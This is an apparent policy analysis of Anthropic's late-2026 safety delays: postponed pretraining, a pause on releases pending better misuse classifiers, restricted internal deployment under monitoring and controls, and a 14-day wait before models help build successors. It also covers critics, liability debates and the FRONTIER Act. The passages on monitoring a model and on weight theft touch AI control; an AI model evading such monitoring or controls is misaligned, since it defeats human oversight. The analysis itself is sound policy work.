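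| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | A small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Other uses of the model; research with older models | 14 days after training; Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

### The six-week error

Several news reports merged these delays into a six-week hold on a new product. Johnson combines three separate delays, writing that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model, limiting its use by employees, and giving researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, makes this error in the headline and opening line, then correctly reports that Anthropic pushed back training. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, says at one point that Anthropic has paused the model's development,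 which is too broad because some of the research continues.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) correctly reports a pause on releases, but Amodei did not say how many weeks it would last. The six-week delay applies only to the start of pretraining for a model that does not exist yet, as Lotz and ABC News correctly reported.

Anthropic hopes to begin pretraining a new Claude model in January, not release it in the middle of that month. The later stages of training and the safety tests come after pretraining. Anthropic has not named the model or given a launch date. It could release a different model sooner, because the pause on releases ends when the filters improve, regardless of what happens to the pretraining run.

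### The postponed training run

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but put it off by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company decided the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

This security work protects the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers without Anthropic's filters or monitoring, and Anthropic can't get them back. A company that waits until training ends to secure the weights leaves a nearly finished model exposed for weeks, so it makes sense to finish this work first. Some alignment work also has to come early, because a developer chooses the pretraining data before the run starts.

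Amodei writes that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any "credible concern that such an incident had occurred". He says Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Some readers had reason to wonder about this, because Nolan reports that rumours spread in the industry over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic soon published a paper on the subject and said that it had no real-world consequences. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed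 no immediate threat to the public.

Amodei's denial covers incidents, and a discovery during testing is not an incident, so his statement could be true even if the cryptography results made Anthropic more worried about theft. There is no evidence that they did. But a model that can find weaknesses in cryptography is well worth stealing, so the results support his stated reason for the delay, whether or not he had them in mind.

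Anthropic is still looking for better training methods. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by days, not weeks, because of the software overhang this research creates.

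Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so it will judge its own progress. A published target, such as a simulated theft that the new defences must withstand, would let outsiders judge it too. Deutscher reports that Amodei suggests a similar test for the whole industry, in which auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to find out how well companies protect their weights.

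### Finished models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's pause on releases concerns **misuse classifiers**, programs that check customers' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that its classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A classifier that misses one bad request in a thousand may be good enough for a model that can write a crude phishing email, but it is much less acceptable for one that can break into a company's network.

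Amodei says the pause has delayed some launches, but he does not name the models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and as of December 1 they were still the newest models it listed as publicly available. If the pause covers models of that kind, it must have begun after November 9 and was no more than three weeks old when Amodei announced it. That is too short for outsiders to tell a pause from an ordinary gap between releases.

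The word "general" also means Anthropic could still give a new model to selected customers, as it has done with Mythos. Birchler (2026), in *AI thinks different*, notes that the organisations using Mythos include makers of some of the most sensitive and widely used software in the world. A limited release like this has a safety benefit, because it gives defenders time to find holes in their software before attackers get an equally capable model.

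Anthropic delayed one frontier model's full internal deployment and limited its use "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". Monitoring and controls protect Anthropic and others from the model itself, rather than protecting the public from Anthropic's customers as classifiers do. Amodei does not say there which model it was, how many people could use it or for how long. If he published those details, other companies could copy the procedure, which is how he says the Race to the Top works.

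These two delays can have opposite effects. Suppose Anthropic finishes training a frontier model on June 1, and its monitoring is already good enough for staff to use the model. Under the 14-day rule, the model may start helping to build its successor on June 15. If the classifiers are still too weak, customers may not get it until September. For two and a half months, the model would speed up Anthropic's research while nobody else could use or study it. Patel's proposal to tie internal research to public release is meant to prevent this. A pause on releases protects the public from misuse, but it does not slow AI's contribution to AI research, and it can widen the gap between what Anthropic has and what everyone else can see.

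### Fourteen days, as an experiment

Amodei calls the voluntary waiting period "a first small step" and says Anthropic will adopt it "as an experiment". The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

The promise has not yet required Anthropic to wait, because it applies only when the company finishes training another model that advances the frontier. Anthropic has postponed the start of one model's training to January, and that model will finish training some time later. An upgrade to an existing model could trigger the wait sooner if Anthropic decides it advances the frontier.

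Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and less than a sixth of the longest. Häggström writes that the offer's inadequacy "very nearly makes me speechless". Forecasters such as Lifland and Gould and Bostock expect it to gain a few weeks if the wait stays in force throughout.

Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique. Anthropic will now have to decide several points that Amodei's proposed law leaves open, such as when training ends and whether fixing a bug in a training program counts as improving future models. It will also learn how often its engineers are tempted to break the rule, and whether its records would show it if they did. Congress could write a better law if the company publishes what it learns, but otherwise the experiment will benefit only Anthropic.

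### Staff, software and 18,000 security issues

While the pretraining run is on hold, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Nolan. In recent months it had already reassigned dozens of other technical staff to this work indefinitely, mostly from three teams central to the business: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and inference, which runs the finished models for users.

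Moving staff out of capabilities research may slow Anthropic more than postponing the run does. Suppose those people had supplied a tenth of the labour in that research (an invented share). Under Greenblatt's formula, software would then improve about 6 percent more slowly (0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.94), and the company would lose roughly three weeks of progress over a year. The real loss could be smaller, since Anthropic can hire replacements or give the work to AI agents. But the moves have no set end date, whereas the postponed run is supposed to start in January.

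Amodei also reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He says this number is typical of what companies find when they search for flaws with AI, and doesn't mean that Anthropic was unusually insecure. Birchler agrees that, from what he has seen of other companies that scanned their software with Mythos, 18,000 is "nowhere near the highest number out there". He adds that many of these companies had passed formal security audits, paid outsiders to report bugs and employed their own teams of attackers, and Mythos still found thousands of flaws they had missed.

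The figure is weak evidence of how safe the weights are now, because it counts every "issue" alike, from an outdated library that no attacker could reach to a flaw that gives an attacker direct access. It also does not show how many flaws remain. At most, one can conclude that Anthropic is safer than it was and that it trained its current models on systems that contained many of these flaws.

Two other changes target theft more directly. Gangwar says Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models, and Deutscher reports that the company is also replacing other companies' software with its own code. An attacker who compromises a widely used component can get into every company that runs it, and replacing the component removes that route. But thousands of outside engineers have tested the software being replaced, while only Anthropic's staff and models have checked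 the new code, so the change helps only if that code is good.

None of this work covers software that other companies build on Anthropic's technology. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in products based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 to let AI assistants operate other computer systems. Many were still unfixed in late November. Alt Security did not report any breach of Anthropic's own systems.

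### What six weeks cost

Amodei expects readers to find six weeks short, but he calls it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the size of the delay because they are measuring different things. If the next Claude model comes out six weeks late, Anthropic loses six weeks of sales of its best product, and some customers may sign contracts with a competitor in the meantime. Anthropic bears these losses even if the research behind the model has hardly slowed. The world gains much less time than Anthropic gives up, so the postponement is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue for safety, but it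 is an inefficient way to improve safety.

How much the delays hurt Anthropic also depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI has paused some of its own training, and if both companies are delayed by about the same amount, neither loses much ground to the other. Google, as Rojas notes, has continued to release new models frequently, so Anthropic could still lose ground to it.

Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. On November 30 Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent at the opening and closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent on the day and 28 percent above the $83 offering price. The company had made its stock market debut on November 19, after selling $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. Matthews puts its valuation at the debut at about $2 trillion. In the week after the debut, the shares had fallen below the offering price and then partly recovered.

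Nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay, because the rumours about encryption were circulating at the same time and OpenAI published its own plan a few hours after Amodei's essay. Neither a rise nor a fall in the price could show why Anthropic acted, including whether Amodei was sincere or trying to please shareholders.

### How far the promises bind

Only the 14-day wait is labeled an experiment, but Anthropic has not permanently committed to any of the four delays. It can end the pause on releases when it judges its classifiers good enough, and it can start pretraining in January if it is satisfied. The same people who chose the delays can cancel them without breaking a promise.

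Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models whenever it could not meet the policy's safety standards for them. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, as Transformer reported at the time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the world may end up less safe.

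Amodei's November plan has the same structure. He recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone and adopts one of 14 days for Anthropic alone. The Straits Times attributes this gap to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, offers a more principled defence. Suppose Amodei thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, unless it persuaded the others to stop too.

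Any company that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can use this defence, and OpenAI's executives could make the same argument about Anthropic. The defence also does not explain why the wait should be as short as 14 days. In the earlier illustration, a 90-day wait delayed a company by 180 days over six models, which could well erase a lead of a few months. But a 30-day wait would delay it by only 60 days, so a company three months ahead would still be ahead. Amodei has a reason not to adopt his full proposal alone, but that reason does not prevent him from offering a good deal more than he has.

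Critics attacked Anthropic's record shortly before the essay appeared. On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the February policy change. By November 24 the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. On the first day of trading, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon, the researcher who had resigned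 in September, spoke to them.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they can hardly have agreed on what a safe company would do, so their number is weak evidence about Anthropic's safeguards. The complaint about February is stronger, because it concerns something Anthropic did, and the November measures do not undo it. Outsiders can see when a company breaks a commitment that it wrote in advance with conditions attached, but they have no such test for a delay that the company chooses afterwards, however welcome the delay is.

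In November, Anthropic held back its own pretraining run without waiting for a law or a rival's agreement, though in February it had declined to promise that it would do so. Amodei claims this is part of a pattern, and that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed these decisions closely, only partly agrees. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances outsiders cannot easily see have forced its decision.

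A second commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, suspects that the postponement may not have changed Anthropic's plans much. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway, and then scheduled the large run for January because that was convenient. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that after such a public statement an employee would probably expose the deception. That offers some protection, but only against blatant deception. If a company was going to be a month late anyway and found good uses for the time, a whistleblower would have little to report.

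Outsiders could check the claim by looking at how Anthropic uses its computing power. The delay held back capabilities if the chips meant for pretraining went to safety work or to customers, but much less so if they went to reinforcement learning on other frontier models. In the autumn, Anthropic dropped METR's planned review of how it divides its computing power, so for now the public has only Amodei's word. METR's staff still work inside the company, however, and could ask to see the training schedule as it stood in October.

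## Objections from conservatives and the industry

When Anthropic held back its own training run in November, it did what conservative critics had told it to do two months earlier. They had argued that a company worried about its own models should stop building them and leave everyone else alone. They also argue that Amodei's rules would protect Anthropic from competitors, that a law would apply to companies far from the frontier, and that lawsuits discipline AI companies better than a regulator would. Some of these critics were answering the September essay, some the draft bill that leaked in October, and some the November essay. The three differ enough that a good objection to one may not apply to another.

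### Permission to slow down

David Sacks answered the September essay on the evening it appeared. Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. He wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it, and told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". Two days later, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative news site Townhall, took up his argument.

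Republican leaders said much the same that weekend. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, recounts that House Speaker Mike Johnson went on two Sunday programmes to oppose a moratorium and to say that AI companies have a corporate responsibility to make their products safe. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, said on Fox that the administration would like the private sector to run any slowdown. (He added that it was studying a kill switch, which is hard to square with leaving safety to the companies.)

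This objection has substance beyond the charge of hypocrisy. The leading companies can stop without a law, and the frontier would then stay where it is until a third company catches up. The burden would fall on the companies that believe in the danger and on their customers, and no official would gain a new power to misuse.

Amodei replies that one defector undoes the restraint. Here the defector would be the third company, which might need only a few months to catch up. Sacks's advice also has a legal problem, because antitrust law makes it risky for two competitors to *agree* not to build something.

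Johnson's version has a different weakness, which is that a responsibility nobody enforces binds only the companies that accept it, and plenty of people in the industry think the fears are exaggerated. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." A developer who agrees with him has no reason to slow down. That does no harm if Sacks is right, but if he is wrong, much of the damage from a careless company's model will fall on people who never bought it, and the company has little reason to consider that damage when it decides how fast to go. The case for leaving everything to the companies therefore depends on a judgement that the danger is small.

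Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back training without anyone's permission, so Sacks was right that they could. But Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone. A company worried that its rivals wouldn't wait would accept only a short delay on its own, but so would a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little.

### The charge of regulatory capture

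Amodei's critics use "regulatory capture" to mean large companies asking for rules because the rules will keep small ones out. This differs slightly from the usual meaning, which is that a regulator has come to serve the companies it oversees. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of capture, hype and "doomerism".

Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, makes a detailed case against the October draft. It counts only five companies large enough to be covered: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. It argues that these companies can adapt cheaply, while a company that grows into the group would face the high cost of setting up a safety team, outside evaluations and a reporting system all at once. Huxiu adds that Anthropic might even profit, because government buyers could copy the law's requirements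 into their tenders and Anthropic already has the procedures and reputation to satisfy them. By Huxiu's figures, Anthropic held 41 percent of the market for business AI subscriptions in June, just ahead of OpenAI's 39.5 percent.

Karpf, who is not on the right, shares the suspicion. He wants governments rather than companies to set the pace, and he pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion market.

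A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose that complying with a law costs every company $20 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 4 percent for one that takes in $500 million, and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. Whether Amodei's five principles would burden small developers in this way depends first on whether the law covers them.

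| Principle | Main cost to a company | Effect on a small developer, if covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Specialists' time at the start of every training run and every new internal use | Heavy, because the work does not shrink much with the company |
| Government testing | Delay, and the chance of a block | Moderate; a start-up with one product suffers more from a late launch |
| Embedded evaluators | Access, office space, staff time and security | Heavy; a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would equal a fifth of a 30-person company |
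| Waiting period | Slower research after each large advance | None if the law compares models with the frontier; real if it compares them with the company's own earlier models |
| Pacing the frontier | A cap on research computing, or blocked models | Little under capability thresholds; a percentage cap would bind small companies too |

The assessments, tests and evaluators have fixed costs that favour big companies. But the waiting period and the capability thresholds mostly hold back the leading company, and rivals can catch up while it waits. A company that only wanted to keep competitors out would have little reason to propose the waiting period or the thresholds.

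This defence is incomplete, because a slower frontier could also protect a leader by giving customers less reason to switch. If models improve less from one season to the next, a company with 41 percent of the market may keep its share. That would be most likely under a cap that slowed every company proportionally, since no rival could then quickly overtake the leader.

Some safety advocates suspect Anthropic's motives for nearly the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sees the October draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from the government after its fight with the Pentagon. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A court deciding whether to block a model would have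 to consider the harm to the developer, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The danger also had to be imminent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), and Huxiu observes that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have qualified.

It is hard to argue both that the draft's audits are too weak and that they would shut out start-ups, since cheap, undemanding audits would not keep many out. For the October text, the criticism that the audits are weak seems better supported. The November principles are more demanding, with licensed testers and evaluators who work inside the company, so a newly covered company would pay more and the charge of regulatory capture is stronger. The force of that charge then depends almost entirely on how the law defines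 "frontier".

### The cutoff of 10^25 FLOP

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on November 30, after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sacks objected to one such threshold, which would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as much. Sacks said that smaller firms and independent developers would therefore face costs meant for the most advanced systems, which rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

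There is no good evidence that the 10^25 FLOP cutoff Sacks criticized is part of Amodei's November essay, though readers could easily assume it is because Sacks was responding to Amodei's appeal. The figure dates to June, when Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments. The company later turned parts of the framework into the draft bill, which it was already showing to lawmakers when it leaked in October. Sacks was criticizing the figure six weeks before the November essay came out. On October 17 he asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier, and warned that a "new Anthropic-written safety bill" would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. Although Amodei runs the company that proposed the cutoff, Parekh describes his November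 principles as applying only to companies at or near the frontier.

The draft also left out the ideas in Amodei's September essay. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement in full. Objections to the draft's cutoff are therefore not yet objections to the waiting period or to pacing, whose scope nobody has written down.

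Anthropic's framework applies a financial test as well as the compute cutoff. It covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's June article *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that this captures a small number of companies.

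A rough calculation shows how much difference the second half makes. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. The run would then need

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, and a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.4 billion. Plenty of start-ups can raise $14 million, so Sacks is right that a line based on computing alone would catch companies nowhere near the frontier. But a start-up that spends $14 million on training and earns $30 million a year would be exempt under the framework.

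His objection to the October draft is strong only if the drafters dropped the test of revenue and spending. They appear to have kept it, since Cimino said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, and Huxiu applies both tests to it.

The claim that the law would "eventually" cover more companies is harder to dismiss. Computing gets cheaper, so more companies will cross 10^25 FLOP every year, and more of them will earn $500 million from AI as the industry grows. The framework adjusts that figure for inflation but not for growth. Many American companies also build products on models whose weights anyone can download. A successful software company might train such a model further, using 10^22 FLOP of its own. If the law counts the computing that went into the original model, this company would exceed the computing cutoff without having trained a frontier model. Anthropic's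 wording, "AI models requiring more than" the cutoff, could support that reading. Congress could prevent it by counting only the computing that a developer uses itself.

Raising the cutoff to 10^27 would spare these companies but could miss capable models, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below even the lower cutoff. The framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, and it suggests a threshold based on capabilities later on. If dangerous models become cheap to train, such a review would bring in more small companies, which Sacks would dislike even more.

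Existing laws set different compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 starts at 10^26. Anthropic's position on the revenue cutoff has moved in the direction Sacks wants. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, called for exempting smaller developers and gave an example cutoff of around $100 million a year. The June framework raised that fivefold, which weakens the claim that the aim is to burden small competitors.

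### Lawsuits instead of approval

In September, Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and that Amodei and Altman should stop demanding an approval process that "supersedes" liability.

Liability is a serious alternative to review before release. A court can determine what caused an actual injury, while a regulator has to judge a model's danger before anything has happened, with methods that even METR's researchers consider immature. Companies know their own models best, and having to pay for damage gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Harmless products reach customers without waiting for approval, and an official who dislikes a company can't use a liability rule to shut it down.

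American law also partly supports the fear that approval will displace liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device bars most state-law suits claiming that the device is unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug whose label the federal regulator had approved. The device statute expressly displaced state requirements, while the drug statute had no such provision for prescription drugs. Congress can therefore require approval and preserve liability if it writes the law carefully. Cimino did not help Anthropic's case by citing the federal rules for high-risk medical devices as a precedent for preemption.

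But Amodei has asked for both regulation and liability. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he says that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies". He also rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety. Anthropic had already said in its June framework that obeying a federal law should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". A company could pass every test and still lose in court to somebody it had injured through carelessness. A jury might count the test results in the company's favour, but it would not have to.

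The October draft followed this only in part. Cimino said it preserved state common law on liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation. But Hashim said it would have barred state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The main argument against relying on liability alone is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. A developer worth $2 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $20 billion. A developer worth $20 billion has an expected loss of $200 million, one five-hundredth of the expected harm. Liability therefore deters small companies least, which is a problem for critics who want to spare those companies from regulation.

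Courts would also struggle to establish who was responsible. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with the help of three models and a textbook, the victims' families would have to show which developer's carelessness mattered. If people lose control of an AI system, there may be no court to hear a case. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but agrees that it is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned.

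Sacks has the stronger argument on ordinary harms. If an AI accountant makes the same error in 10,000 tax returns, the customers know who injured them, the company can afford to pay, and nobody needed a federal agency to examine the model in advance. His remedy suits most of the damage that AI does today, but it is least suited to the dangers Amodei's proposed law addresses, where the harm may be enormous and come all at once.

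Constantin writes that Europe made Sacks's choice in 2025 and will start to enforce it on December 9, when strict product liability will extend to standalone software. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Yet Europe also has the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their risks, so it combines liability with regulation, as Amodei recommends.

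The European rule makes developers pay for more of the damage they cause than Amodei's proposal would. He would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care" and divide responsibility according to fault, so a careful company whose model did great harm might owe nothing. Anyone who wants lawsuits to replace a regulator therefore has good reason to prefer the European rule.

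### A chilly reception, with exceptions

On December 1, National Review, a leading conservative magazine, said the November proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Sacks's reaction fits that description, as does a White House adviser's complaint, reported by EconoTimes, that Anthropic's rules could burden start-ups. But the description is too sweeping, because OpenAI proposed limits of its own on the same day, and Lifland and Mowshowitz, who both want more than Amodei proposes, support many of his measures.

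Investors were closer to indifferent. The brokerage Wedbush expected the essay to have no material effect on Anthropic's revenue or its computing costs and needs in the near term. Nvidia's and Meta's interests in the November text are clearer than their positions on it. A cap on research computing could reduce Nvidia's sales, though companies might use the freed chips to serve customers. Meta might gain from a waiting period that mainly held back the companies ahead of it. Both companies' chief executives had signed the White House accord in September, which does not limit the pace of development.

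Reactions to the September essay had been angrier. Two days after it appeared, Trump called the risk from AI a "HOAX" pushed by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, reports that the Pentagon, congressional Republicans and executives at the data company Palantir amplified his message. Their main argument was that the US had to beat China. They also blamed fear of AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about the technology.

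Nicastro, writing in The American Conservative, disagreed with them. He thought the need for a political response was becoming urgent, though he made fun of the phrase "pace the frontier", which sounded to him like walking back and forth along a border. That week Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington alongside the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte had already introduced the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, and Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft.

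Johnson does not oppose every federal rule for the industry. The same week he told AI companies to take responsibility for safety, his leadership scheduled a vote on a bill about who should pay for the power lines and substations that large data centres need. The bill had passed its committee 52 to 0. Saunders observes that households can see their stake in electricity costs without taking a side on superintelligence. However, the bill would only require state regulators and utilities to consider charging data centres the full cost.

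Among Republicans in office, Governor Spencer Cox of Utah came closest to Amodei's position. After hearing Johnson's remarks read aloud on CBS's *Face the Nation* on September 13, he ruled out a moratorium but said the federal government needed to play "a much bigger role". He added that he was embarrassed by Congress's response "to just about everything in our country right now".

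## What the Congress of January 2027 could enact

The Congress that embarrassed Cox goes out of office on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both houses of the next one for Trump's last two years as president. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites the Associated Press's count on the morning after the vote, when at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. The new majority can open investigations, bargain over spending and reject Trump's nominees. It cannot easily make law by itself, because Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

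A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, told the Associated Press in November that they "will make AI a top priority of the new Democratic majority" and are working on comprehensive legislation, according to Stanton. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called his members together in September to debate what to do about AI, as Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis*. That week he pointed to the work of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as an example of what his party was doing on AI, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Neither leader endorsed Amodei's plan in these statements.

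### What voters asked for

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent think development is too slow. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). These figures show that people want action, but not that they support any particular one of the five principles. A person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a federal agency to decide which models a company may train.

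The election results are ambiguous in the same way. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, writes that voters in 10 states chose limits in all but one of more than 40 local measures on data centres. She also cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Votes against data centres don't show what voters think about recursive self-improvement, so Trahan's evidence supports rules on construction better than rules on models.

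The election results may have more effect through campaign money. Leading the Future, a group funded by the AI industry, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Hashim expects this to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money.

### The FRONTIER Act

Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again in January. The most developed bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, by Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. Three members of each party sponsored it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, prompted by the Hugging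 Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The bill gives bigger developers more duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when deploying it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A developer that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must retain a licensed outside evaluator, which can see unredacted records at any time. Sacks's complaint about start-ups hardly applies to a bill with these thresholds.

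An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. A company that defies an order can be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. The government can suspend a model without first winning in court, which Anthropic's October draft would have required.

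The evaluators' test would be more permissive than "catastrophic risk" may suggest. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has reduced the risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would save 100,000 lives by speeding up drug research and has a 1 percent chance of killing a million people. The expected deaths are 10,000, so the model could pass. Amodei, who weighs cures against dangers, might accept such a test, but Häggström would not, nor would Scher and colleagues.

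The text also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the department could not extend the law to it, and Congress would have to pass an amendment.

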